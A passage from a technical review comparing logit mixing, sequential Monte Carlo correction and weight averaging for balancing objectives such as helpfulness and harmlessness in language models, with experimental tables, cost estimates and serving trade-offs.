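Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a correction built on this identity, called independence Metropolis–Hastings. The software generates several answers from the token-level mixture and starts with the first. It then goes through the others in turn, switching whenever the new answer has a higher ρ than the current one, and otherwise switching with probability equal to the new ρ divided by the current ρ. In the example, two candidates raise the probability of starting with A from 50% to 60%, and three raise it to 62%. A simpler method picks one candidate at random in proportion to ρ,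 which gives 56% with two candidates. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that, for the same number of candidates, Metropolis–Hastings is always at least as close to the response-level mixture as the simpler method.

Neither method can return an answer that the token-level mixture never generated, which is a serious limit for long answers. Kurennoy and colleagues show that if an answer consists of many independent repetitions of a conflict like the one above, the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with length. By their formula, 100 repetitions of the two-token example require roughly 24 candidates, and 500 require about 7 million.

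Adjusting each token's probabilities separately can also give the wrong distribution when only one model is used. To improve a model's reasoning, Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample whole answers in proportion to the model's probability raised to a power. They prove that the common shortcut, lowering the temperature, gives a different distribution because it sharpens each token's probabilities separately. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the two distributions again differ by a factor for each token that depends on the token's possible continuations. Several groups have built samplers to correct for this factor, but *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that the samplers it tested did not reproduce the intended distribution accurately with realistic amounts of computation.

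### Sequential Monte Carlo

Chan and colleagues correct the mixture during writing instead of waiting for complete answers. Their method, sequential Monte Carlo, works as follows for a product of models:

1. Start several empty answers, called particles. The main tests used ten.
2. Extend each particle with a token drawn from the token-level mixture.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by z, so that disagreement lowers it.
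4. If the weights have become too uneven, draw a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to weight. This duplicates promising answers and drops weak ones.
5. Continue until every answer has ended. The weighted answers approximate the response-level mixture, and the approximation becomes exact as the number of particles grows without limit.

The same procedure works for other ways of combining models. Chan and colleagues tested four ways of scoring an answer: the lowest probability any model gives it, the product of the models' probabilities (which is logit mixing), their average, and the highest. The first two favour answers that are plausible under every model, while the last two keep answers that are plausible under only one.

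The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Most tests mixed one model's outputs under two prompts, weighted equally, with 100 questions per task. The tasks were sorting words, writing SQL database queries, producing data in a required JSON format, school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU). The table shows Llama's accuracy, measured as the weighted share of correct answers.

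| Method | Word sorting | SQL | JSON | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better single prompt | 37.1% | 36.9% | 86.1% | 73.6% | 58.3% |
| Lowest probability | 43.2% | 42.4% | 89.7% | 76.5% | 57.2% |
| Product | 41.2% | 41.9% | 88.9% | 78.1% | 54.5% |
| Average probability | 37.5% | 39.3% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 49.7% |
| Highest probability | 35.3% | 38.1% | 85.1% | 73.4% | 46.8% |

Across all three models and five tasks, the product beat probability averaging in 14 of 15 cases and tied in the other. But it was more accurate than the better single prompt in only 8 of the 15. For Qwen on GSM8K, it scored 77.2%, while the better prompt alone scored 84.8%.

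Averaging models' probabilities for whole answers is equivalent to choosing one model at random and letting it write the entire answer. The expected accuracy and reward are therefore averages of the individual models' results. With equal weights, a mixture of two models scores exactly halfway between them on each objective. Multiplying the probabilities instead can do better, because it can favour compromise answers that neither model produces often.

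Most of that comparison concerns which combining rule to use, and there is less evidence that better sampling helps. When Phi sorted words, using ten particles instead of the token-level product raised accuracy from 26.2% to 28.5%, though the 95% intervals overlapped slightly. In general, accuracy for the product and the lowest-probability rule rose as the first few particles were added and leveled off by about ten. Turning off the resampling in step 4 made almost no difference, so the gains came mainly from the weights.

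Mixing outputs takes considerably more computation. On the JSON task, Llama took 0.33 seconds per question with one prompt and 1.93 seconds with a token-level mixture of two. Sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with ten particles and 19.54 seconds with 75. Models that divide text into different tokens have to be combined byte by byte, which took between 76 and 155 seconds with ten particles.

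None of these tests measured an alignment trade-off. The models had not been trained on different rewards, the weights were equal, and every task had a clear standard of correctness. When two prompts for the same task lead to the same answer, their agreement is evidence that the answer is right. But a helpful model and a harmless model give different answers because they were trained for different objectives, so an answer that both consider likely is a compromise, and its value depends on the preference weights.

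### Does the correction improve alignment trade-offs?

Kurennoy and colleagues tested models trained for different objectives, using versions of the small open model Gemma 4 E2B. They trained one pair for accuracy and brevity on GSM8K, and the other for helpfulness and harmlessness using the preferences of two separate reward models. Over stretches of up to four tokens, with a restricted choice of tokens, they could measure the gap directly. It was tiny, with an average KL divergence of about 0.001 midway through an answer at equal weights. Over full answers, also at equal weights, the average divergence was much larger, at least 1.64 for the mathematics pair and at least 0.28 for the helpful and harmless pair.

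In mathematics, correcting the mixture with 17 candidates raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the preference weights, and shortened answers by 16 to 42 tokens. Three candidates gave most of the accuracy gain and, when generated in parallel, added 16% to 20% to the waiting time. A majority vote among the same 17 answers was 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate than the correction, but it returned longer answers.

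For helpfulness and harmlessness, the correction with 17 candidates raised harmlessness slightly and lowered helpfulness by more. The weighted reward fell when helpfulness had a weight of 0.5 or 0.75, and showed no clear change at 0.25. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees an improvement only in the reward minus the KL penalty, and only if the original models are perfect. But a developer who cares mainly about the reward would have used the compute for 17 answers and got a slightly worse result.

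Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, compared token-level and response-level mixtures with models trained on the combined rewards. The models were versions of Qwen3-0.6B, and the rewards were simple measures of the text, such as readability and variety of vocabulary. For three combined rewards at two strengths, they generated 64 answers to each of 16 prompts from the token-level mixture, then reweighted those answers to imitate the response-level mixture. The reweighting hardly changed the reward. In all six settings, the response-level mixture was further from the trained model than the token-level mixture was, and in five the difference was statistically significant.

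One possible explanation is that the response-level formula describes a perfectly trained model, while the model used for comparison was only partly optimised. The answers were also short, which left less room for disagreement to build up. On present evidence, the missing factor is a real flaw in how the theory is applied to language models, but it is probably not the main reason mixtures perform worse than retrained models.

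### Why a weight-averaged model has no such gap

A weight-averaged model is an ordinary language model, so its probability for a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities. Sampling one token at a time therefore follows its distribution over answers exactly, without leaving out a factor or needing extra candidates.

That distribution may still be wrong. Weight averaging is justified as an approximation of logit mixing at each step, so a good approximation reproduces the token-level mixture, including its error. If the two models in the example differed only in their final linear layer, averaging their weights would give A a probability of exactly 0.5, not 0.625. Retraining on the weighted reward can avoid the error, because the reward applies to whole answers and training can make B less likely when the answers that follow it score badly.

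## Which method gives better trade-offs in experiments?

In 2024, Shi and colleagues found that logit mixing usually earned slightly higher rewards than weight averaging. Of two comparisons by other researchers in 2025, one found that the methods performed about equally well, and the other scored weight averaging higher, although a puzzling feature of its design makes that result hard to trust. In some experiments, training the models better before averaging them improved the trade-off more than switching from averaging to mixing did.

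### The 2024 tests on Llama 2 and Alpaca

Shi and colleagues compared multi-objective decoding (MOD) with rewarded soups on three main tasks. The models had 7 billion parameters and are old by current standards.

| Task | Reference model | Training | Objectives | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit Summary | Llama 2, fine-tuned on summaries | PPO | Summary quality, faithfulness | 2,000 |
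| Helpful Assistant | Llama 2, fine-tuned on Anthropic's dialogues | PPO | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | 2,000 |
| Safety Alignment | Alpaca | DPO | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 200 |

Each PPO run lasted 100 batches. The safety models were trained on about 10,000 examples with separate labels for the better answer and the safer answer. The researchers repeated that training with four penalties: KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and two α-divergences. On Reddit Summary, they varied the preference weights in steps of 0.1, which gave 11 settings. The soups used the preference weights directly as averaging coefficients, without tuning. Off-the-shelf reward models graded the answers, and on the first two tasks the same reward models also supplied the training signal.

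On Reddit Summary, MOD's front generally lay above those of rewarded soups and retraining. On Helpful Assistant, MOD beat rewarded soups for every pair of objectives, but retraining gave a better balance between harmlessness and humour. On Safety Alignment, MOD generally beat rewarded soups under all four penalties. MOD lost slightly to MODPO, a retraining method that builds the weighted trade-off into DPO and works only with the KL penalty.

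In theory, retraining should do at least as well as logit mixing, because it directly searches for the model that mixing approximates. It did worse on Reddit Summary, probably because 100 batches of PPO left the retrained models short of their optimum. A longer or better-tuned run might have reversed the result.

Another test used Mistral 7B models trained with DPO for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. Shi and colleagues stopped the training early to see how the methods perform with imperfect models. The table shows the average of five quality scores at equal weights.

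| Penalty in training | MOD | Rewarded soup | Best single-aim model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 59.52 | 57.78 | 58.95 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 59.41 | 57.59 | 58.48 |
| α-divergence, 0.3 | 56.02 | 54.43 | 57.19 |
| α-divergence, 0.5 | 56.39 | 51.71 | 56.85 |

MOD beat the soup in every row, but it beat the best single model only in the first two. In the last row, the soup scored below all three models that went into it. The comparison covers one setting of the weights and 200 prompts, so the smaller differences may be noise.

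### What the 12.8% gain measures

Shi and colleagues' headline result is that MOD improves on rewarded soups by 12.8% when three objectives count equally. This figure comes from one setting on Helpful Assistant. MOD scored 0.15 for helpfulness, 0.50 for harmlessness and 0.67 for humour, averaging 0.44. The soup scored 0.49, 0.22 and 0.46, averaging 0.39. The difference of 0.05 is 12.8% of the soup's average.

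That percentage depends on the reward models' arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to every score would leave the rankings unchanged, but it would raise the averages to 1.44 and 1.39 and shrink the gain to under 4%.

The table shows the weighted reward at all ten settings that mix the three objectives. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the best single-aim model's weighted reward at each setting.

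| Weights (helpful, harmless, humorous) | MOD | Rewarded soup | Best single-aim model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 (humour) |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 (harmlessness) |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 (harmlessness) |
| Equal | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 (humour) |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 (humour) |
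| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 (humour) |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 (helpfulness) |

MOD led at seven settings, and the soups led at three, where helpfulness had a weight of at least 0.4. Neither method dominated the other, because at every setting the soup scored higher for helpfulness while MOD scored higher for harmlessness and humour. The two methods therefore produced different trade-offs from the same weights.

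Better coefficients would therefore help the soups. For a developer who values the three objectives equally, the soup with coefficients of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 averages 0.51, well above MOD's 0.44 at equal weights. But the developer could tune MOD's weights too. With either method, the best of the ten settings for this developer is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which averages 0.65 for MOD and 0.61 for the soup. MOD still scores higher, but its lead is about a third smaller.

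The last column shows a more troubling result for both methods. At all ten settings, one of the single-aim models earned a higher weighted reward than either combination. Even picking one of the three models at random for each prompt would average 0.41 at equal weights, more than the soup earned and only slightly less than MOD.

This is consistent with the theory, because logit mixing maximises the reward minus the KL penalty, not the reward alone. In one version of the earlier three-answer example, the exact mixture also earned less reward than either single-aim model but still scored best on the training objective. The same may have happened on Helpful Assistant, but checking would require the KL divergence between each model and the reference model.

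Shi and colleagues did not measure how far MOD strays from the reference model. They say that the method doesn't produce a policy to sample from. This is true of the greedy search they used, but sampling from the mixed probabilities would have provided one. Instead, they printed example answers to show that the mixture stayed close to the reference model, and some of these are not very reassuring. When asked to summarize a post about a housemate's boyfriend who was still active on a dating app, the mixture of the quality and faithfulness models added a "potential gold digger" whom the post never mentioned. In another example, from models trained with an α-divergence, a user wanted help switching off a shop's security cameras during a theft. The mixed answer called this a really bad idea, then suggested looking for a back door or a security flaw to exploit.

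### Mixing models of different sizes

Output mixing can combine models of different sizes, whose parameters can't be averaged directly. Shi and colleagues mixed three models from the open Tülu 2 family: a 7-billion-parameter coding model that had only supervised fine-tuning, and two 13-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, one for safety and one for general quality. The table gives accuracy on reasoning, mathematics and coding tests, and a toxicity score (lower is better). The mixing weights are in the order coding, safety, general.

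| Model or mixture | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxicity | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.68 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.20 |
| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.40 |
| Weights 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 21.95 |
| Weights 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 0.63 | 35.37 |
| Weights 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.58 | 45.12 |

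The last mixture beats the coding model on every test, by 7.9% to 33.3% on the three accuracy measures. The 33.3% gain is in mathematics, where the coding model is by far the weakest of the three models and the general model alone does better than the mixture. Mixing helps most clearly in reasoning, where all three mixtures beat each individual model.

Mixing the three models with equal weights almost halved the coding score compared with the coding model, and took it below the scores of the two models that had no special training in code. Those two models outvoting the coding model can't fully explain this, because a mixture that only followed them should have scored about 26 or 27. Small errors can break a program, so switching between the models' preferred solutions from one token to the next may have produced programs that none of the three would have written. When the researchers mixed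 only the coding and safety models, equal weights gave 36.59, between the two models' own scores.

These models differ in size, so they can't have started from one reference model. The theory therefore doesn't cover them, and the product rule guarantees nothing about their mixture. The good results in reasoning and the loss in coding are both empirical findings.

### An outside comparison on Llama 2

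Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, ran both methods as baselines for their own method. They used Llama 2 7B on two of the same tasks, Helpful Assistant and Reddit Summary, so their results are close to a replication. They compared the fronts by hypervolume, here the area a front covers above a fixed reference point, so higher is better.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Two summary rewards |
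|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| MOD | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |

No difference is larger than 3%, and the soup scores higher in one column. Xie and colleagues describe the two methods' fronts as similar in shape, and suggest this is because both start from the same kind of specialised models. Unlike Shi and colleagues' comparison at fixed weights, hypervolume compares whole fronts, so it doesn't penalise a method for reaching a good balance under the wrong nominal weights. That may be one reason why MOD's advantage is smaller here.

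### A test in which logit mixing came last

The result least favourable to logit mixing comes from Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EMORL*. They trained T5-base, a text model with only 220 million parameters, to write a counsellor's reply to a client's problem that reflected what the client said, showed empathy and read fluently. They trained one model for each aim, using a KL penalty and low-rank adapters, then combined the three in several ways. Automatic classifiers and a language model scored the replies on each aim from 0 to 1.

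| Method | Average of three scores | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with equal reward weights | 0.8397 | 0.7498 |
| Mixing the last hidden states | 0.7907 | 0.6548 |
| Averaging weights | 0.6982 | 0.4324 |
| Mixing logits | 0.5934 | 0.1575 |

A model's last hidden states are the internal features that its final layer turns into logits. Kong and colleagues conclude that mixing logits destroys coherence because it merges disconnected predictions, while mixing hidden states preserves the context each model has built up.

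Simple algebra casts doubt on this explanation. If the three models share the final layer's matrix W, then for hidden states h₁, h₂ and h₃ and coefficients a, b and c

W(ah₁ + bh₂ + ch₃) = aWh₁ + bWh₂ + cWh₃

The left side is hidden-state mixing and the right side is logit mixing, so with the same coefficients the two methods should choose identical tokens, whether or not the hidden states contain richer information. The models probably did share the final layer, since adapters usually leave it unchanged. If so, the gap of 0.20 between the two methods must come from some other difference in how the researchers ran them.

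One possible explanation is the choice of coefficients. For hidden states, Kong and colleagues searched a grid that let each coefficient range from 0 to 1. Across five sets of models, the best values averaged 0.94 for reflection, 0.59 for empathy and 0.09 for fluency. These sum to 1.62, and multiplying all the logits by 1.62 makes sampling noticeably less random, although it doesn't change which token ranks first. If tokens were sampled, a logit mixture whose coefficients summed to one would therefore produce more varied and less fluent text. Another possible explanation is the mixing rule, because the description of logit mixing refers to merging vocabulary probabilities, which could mean averaging probabilities instead of logits.

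If the algebra applies, the score of 0.79 is a fairer estimate of what logit mixing can do on this task, and it beats weight averaging by 0.09. The coefficients for weight averaging may also have been chosen less well, because the researchers searched for them with a gradient-based method that they say often gets stuck. Averaging and mixing performed comparably in the T5-Large experiment by Shi and colleagues, which also suggests that logit mixing doesn't inherently fail on this model family.

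Kong and colleagues asked two mental health experts to rate 640 replies, none of which came from logit mixing. The table shows the experts' ratings, which cover two datasets, next to the automatic scores from the main dataset.

| System | Automatic average | Human average | Automatic fluency | Human fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base before training | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Retraining with equal reward weights | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
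| Mixing the last hidden states | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Averaging weights | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The experts ranked the four systems in the same order as the automatic scores, but saw far smaller differences between them. The automatic judge scored the retrained model well above the untrained one on fluency, while the experts found the untrained one much more fluent. The reward had evidently stopped measuring fluency. The same risk applies to the PPO tests on Llama 2, where the reward models that graded the answers had also guided the training. Readers may not notice a difference of 0.05 on such a scale.

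### Rewarded soups against retraining

Several studies compare weight averaging only with retraining. In 2023, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B with PPO to summarise news stories and Reddit posts, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They traced the front by averaging the weights of two models and by retraining at many reward weights. They measured hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower values are better in their results.

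| Task | Rewarded soups | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Retraining did better on news by about 7%, and the soups did better on Reddit by about 1%. The soups needed only two training runs, so nearly matching retraining is a good result. On four further tests, including question answering and a helpful assistant, Rame and colleagues retrained at most one model, on the average of two rewards, so those tests give little evidence about the rest of the front.

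Later results are more mixed. In the counselling experiment, averaging scored 0.70 and retraining scored 0.84. Xie and colleagues trained T5-large to answer questions, with rewards for factuality, relevance and completeness. For each pair of rewards, averaging had a higher hypervolume than retraining, partly because its fronts had 10 or 11 points and those from retraining had only two or three. When all three rewards were balanced at once, the front from retraining dominated the averaged models.

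### Training models so that they average well

Xie and colleagues think rewarded soups fall short because each model learns from one reward and ignores the others. They illustrate this with two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

- First reward: −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)², which is highest at (1, 1)
- Second reward: −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)², which is highest at (3, −1)

When the two rewards are weighted equally, the best point is (2, −0.6), with an average reward of −2.6. Averaging the two separate optima gives (2, 0), with an average reward of −3.5. The second reward is four times as sensitive to y as the first, so the best compromise is closer to the second reward's preferred y, but plain averaging gives both optima equal shares. Raising the second optimum's share to 5/7 increases the average reward to −2.86, recovering about 70% of the loss.

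Their method, Bone Soup, instead trains each model on a blend of the rewards. In the example, one model learns from a 60:40 blend and the other from a 40:60 blend. Averaging the two models gives about (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best point. In the real experiments, the main reward in each blend has a share of 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers choose this share by running a fifth of the training at each candidate value and comparing the results. For a given set of preference weights, they solve for the averaging coefficients that combine the blends into those weights.

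On the Llama 2 tasks, Bone Soup reached hypervolumes of 1.24, 1.24 and 1.12. The best results from either of the other two combination methods were 1.08, 1.12 and 0.62. These gains are much larger than any difference between MOD and rewarded soups. However, Bone Soup also has a final step that moves the averaged model further from the supervised fine-tuned one, by an amount tuned on validation data. Like decoding-time realignment with λ above 1, this should act much like weakening the KL penalty. The baselines kept their original settings, so some of the gain may come from this extra step rather than from the blended rewards.

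For perfectly trained models, blending would make no difference to logit mixing, because the product rule recovers the same optimum from any set of blends that can express the desired weights. We don't know whether blending would help real mixtures, because Xie and colleagues only averaged their blended models.

Plain averaging shows the same weakness with newer models. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* averaged a mathematics expert and a coding expert, both built from Qwen3-4B. As the coding expert's share grew, accuracy on the MATH-500 test fell from about 85% to below 50%, and no share preserved expert-level performance on both skills. When each expert trained on a 70:30 mix of the two subjects, the averages did well on both across a wide range of shares.

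The paper's other experiment is closer to a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because its two experts had opposite behaviours. One always reasoned at length and the other always answered briefly. Their average was meant to switch between the two on request, but it tended to follow whichever expert had the larger coefficient, regardless of the prompt. Training on 70:30 mixtures again largely preserved the distinction. The choice of coefficients still mattered in these supervised tests. After a search for the best coefficients, a plain average of three Qwen experts scored 83.1% on MATH-500, close to the mathematics expert's 84.4%.

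The training algorithm matters as well. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) used two small versions of Google's PaLM 2 to balance helpfulness against harmlessness in dialogue, and overall quality against factual consistency in summaries. Their method, MO-ODPO, trains one model that reads the preference weights in its prompt. At each step, the model writes two answers under randomly chosen weights, reward models score both, and a DPO update favours the answer with the higher weighted score.

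Across 11 weightings, MO-ODPO's front dominated that of rewarded soups on both tasks and at both model sizes, but it did not dominate the front of soups made from specialists trained with the same online form of DPO. Those soups reached the highest reward on each single objective and had a very wide front. Gupta and colleagues judged their compromises in the middle to be worse, though, because each specialist did badly on the reward it had not trained for. Much of the ordinary soups' weakness therefore came from how their specialists were trained rather than from averaging itself.

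MO-ODPO trained for two epochs and each of the two specialists for one, so the comparison was fair on training effort. Because responses can score well on reward models without being better, Gupta and colleagues also used another model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to compare 1,000 responses. MO-ODPO won more often than each rival, by 3 to 15 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues did not test MOD.

### Averaging an aligned model with its starting point

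Developers also use weight averaging to undo some side effects of alignment. Training a model to be helpful and safe can lower its scores on other tasks, a drop that researchers call the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues interpolated between a model's weights before and after this training, and measured the tax by accuracy and how well the model predicts unseen text.

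Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, also measured calibration. They averaged the weights of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. These models are much newer than those in the MOD tests. The table shows results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and ToxiGen tests whether it avoids toxic text. Higher is better for all three, and lower is better for calibration error.

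| Share of the instruction-tuned model | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.35 | 0.024 | 19.41 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.17 | 0.221 | 41.40 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.24 | 0.353 | 55.45 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.36 | 0.431 | 75.05 | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned model) | 39.82 | 0.533 | 77.08 | 86.4 |

At a share of 0.4, the averaged model is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either of the models it combines, and its calibration error is less than half that of the instruction-tuned model. Hu and colleagues found shares with similar benefits for other models and averaging methods, with larger gains in accuracy for the bigger Gemma models. They attribute the poor calibration to overconfidence. On a set of hard science questions, instruction tuning raised the models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90% while barely changing their accuracy.

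However, a share of 0.4 for the instruction-tuned model works well only for accuracy and calibration. At that share, the averaged model's score for following instructions is little more than half that of the instruction-tuned model. A share of 0.9 avoids most of this loss but still loses 28 points on ToxiGen, about two thirds of the gain from instruction tuning. A developer who picks coefficients by helpfulness alone could therefore remove much of a model's safety training without noticing.

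For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, all nine averaged models scored below the public base model on ToxiGen, at 57.8 to 59.3 against 60.3. These results don't quite support Hu and colleagues' claim that no averaged model is less safe than the base model. The differences are small and may be noise, but they give no reason to assume that an average of two models is at least as safe as the less safe of the two.

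These experiments did not include logit mixing. In the 2024 comparison that did, which used Zephyr-7B, mixing the aligned and reference models' logits gave higher MT-Bench scores than averaging their parameters.

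## What does each method cost, and what access does it need?

Weight averaging and output mixing take the same amount of computation to train, but mixing takes more to run. An averaged model needs only as much computation and memory as any one of the models that went into it, whereas mixing k models needs roughly k times as much for every answer. However, mixing requires access only to the models' predictions over a shared vocabulary, not their parameters, and the models can differ in size. Some forms of mixing use less computation or memory, but each gives up some quality or flexibility.

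### Training and storage

Both methods need one training run per objective. Three objectives therefore take three runs, whereas training a separate model for every weighting of them in steps of one tenth would take 66. Shi and colleagues note that developers usually have fewer than five objectives, while the number of possible user preferences is unlimited.

Averaging also involves searching for good coefficients, as Rame and colleagues describe. The search requires test answers but no further training. Wortsman and colleagues also tried learning the coefficients by gradient descent, but this requires holding all the models in memory at once, which they say hinders its use with large networks.

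A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB when stored as 16-bit numbers, so three specialists need 42 GB of disk space under either method. A developer who wants only one balance can average the three, delete them and keep only the 14 GB averaged model. Storing a retrained model for each of the 66 settings would take 924 GB.

### Running three models with 7 billion parameters

Besides its weights, a model generating text keeps vectors called keys and values in memory for each earlier token, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. This attention cache grows in proportion to both the length of the text and the number of requests in progress, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

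Mixing outputs requires a separate key-value cache for each model, because each model computes its own keys and values. In Llama 2 7B, each of the 32 layers stores a key and a value for every token, each with 4,096 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, or 2.1 GB for a context of 4,096 tokens.

| | Averaged model | Mixture of three |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | 14 GB | 42 GB |
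| Cache for one 4,096-token context | 2.1 GB | 6.4 GB |
| Total for one such context | 16.1 GB | 48.4 GB |
| Forward passes per token | 1 | 3 |
| Full contexts that fit on an 80 GB chip | 30 | 5 |

The last row excludes working memory, but it shows why a mixture can cost a busy service more than three times as much. The mixture leaves less memory for caches and fills it faster.

Newer model designs and lower-precision weights reduce memory use, but mixing three models still takes three times as much memory as running one averaged model. Llama-3.1-8B needs only about 0.13 MB of cache per token because it shares keys and values between attention heads in each layer. Storing weights at 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the three models to 10.5 GB and the averaged model to 3.5 GB.

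When a chip serves a single user, it spends most of its time reading weights from memory. At 2 TB per second, reading the averaged model's 14 GB takes 7 milliseconds for each token, and reading the mixture's 42 GB takes 21. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 3.5 seconds from the averaged model and 10.5 from the mixture. Liu and colleagues estimate that DeRa, which runs two models, doubles time and memory. The slowdown can be larger in real software. In the JSON test by Chan and colleagues, a plain mixture of two prompts took nearly six times as long as one prompt, not counting the extra time for sequential Monte Carlo.

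### What parallel hardware and adapters save

Running each model on its own chip removes most of the delay. At every token, the chips compute their logits at the same time, one of them adds the results, and all of them receive the chosen token. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tried this in a pilot with three models, and it ran about as fast as a single tuned model. But it used three chips instead of one, and running the models in parallel doesn't reduce the total computation or memory they need.

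Low-rank adapters reduce the memory needed for weights. A rank-16 adapter on the four attention matrices in every layer of Llama 2 7B has about 17 million parameters and takes up 34 MB. If each specialist is an adapter of this kind, the shared base and three adapters need about 14.1 GB, instead of 42 GB for three full models. Shi and colleagues used adapters or several machines to handle the memory demands of MOD.

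Specialists that are adapters on a shared base still need separate passes and caches, because once the first adapter changes a layer's output, their internal features differ, and so do their later keys and values. The software can process the three specialists as a batch and read the shared base only once per token, which helps when there are few users. On a busy server, the extra arithmetic and caches still matter.

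Zhu and colleagues tested a different kind of adapter in *Flexible Realignment*. They copied a model's bottom layer, inserted the copy before the original layers, and trained only the copy. The software runs the model with and without this layer and mixes the two sets of logits, so one set of weights serves as both the reference model and the aligned one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the new layer had 222 million parameters and took 50 minutes to train, compared with 3 hours 35 minutes for the whole model.

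Answering still takes almost two full passes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the cache doubles and that throughput can fall. At λ = 2, quality was also lower with the extra layer than with ordinary DeRa. The Qwen model won 50.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard with the extra layer, compared with 58.0% with ordinary DeRa. On the second turn of MT-Bench conversations, it scored 5.58 out of 10 with the extra layer and 8.28 with ordinary DeRa. Zhu and colleagues attribute the low second-turn score to training data that contained only single exchanges.

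Sharing everything except the specialists' output layers reduces the overhead much further. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains one model with a separate output head for each objective. On Qwen2.5-7B, this added about 13% to latency and 7% to memory. If each head is a single linear layer, mixing the heads' logits gives exactly the same result as averaging their weights, so a developer with a fixed balance could average the heads into one and avoid this overhead. However, this design requires all the objectives to share the model's internal features.

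### Serving many preferences at once

Averaging can need more memory than mixing when many users want different balances at the same time. With fully fine-tuned models, averaging needs a separate 14 GB model for each balance in use, so ten balances need 140 GB. Mixing can serve all ten from the same 42 GB, because it applies the preference weights only when it adds the logits. It can also process requests with different balances in one batch.

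Mixing therefore needs less memory for weights with more than three settings, but each request still needs three caches. With ten settings, mixing saves 98 GB of weights but uses an extra 4.3 GB of cache for every full 4,096-token context. At about 23 such contexts in progress, the extra caches cancel the saving, and mixing still takes three times as much computation.

Changing the balance in the middle of a conversation also takes more computation with averaging. A mixture can keep its caches and apply new preference weights from the next token. A service with averaged models has to switch to another model and reprocess the conversation, because the stored keys and values came from different model weights.

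Adapters remove most of mixing's advantage here. A developer could store a merged adapter for each setting, at about 100 MB each in the example above. It is cheaper still to keep the three original adapters and combine them inside each layer. For an input x, an adapted layer computes

W₀x + w₁B₁(A₁x) + w₂B₂(A₂x) + w₃B₃(A₃x)

Adding the adapters' weighted outputs at each layer is equivalent to averaging the adapters' products, so it avoids the cross terms that come from averaging their factors. Each user's setting is three numbers, and each request needs one pass through the base model and one cache. The extra arithmetic is small because the adapters are small. The case for mixing outputs to serve many users is therefore strongest when the specialists are fully fine-tuned models.

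### What access each method needs

| Requirement | Weight averaging | Logit mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | All of them, for every model | None |
| Predictions | Not needed to combine the models | Logits for the whole vocabulary, at every token |
| Architecture and size | Identical | Can differ |
| Starting model | Usually shared | Shared only for the optimality guarantee |
| Vocabulary | Identical | Shared, unless the software translates |

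Mixing outputs can in principle include a model whose owner keeps the parameters private. The owner would have to provide logits for every possible token and let the model continue text that other models helped write, but commercial services may offer neither.

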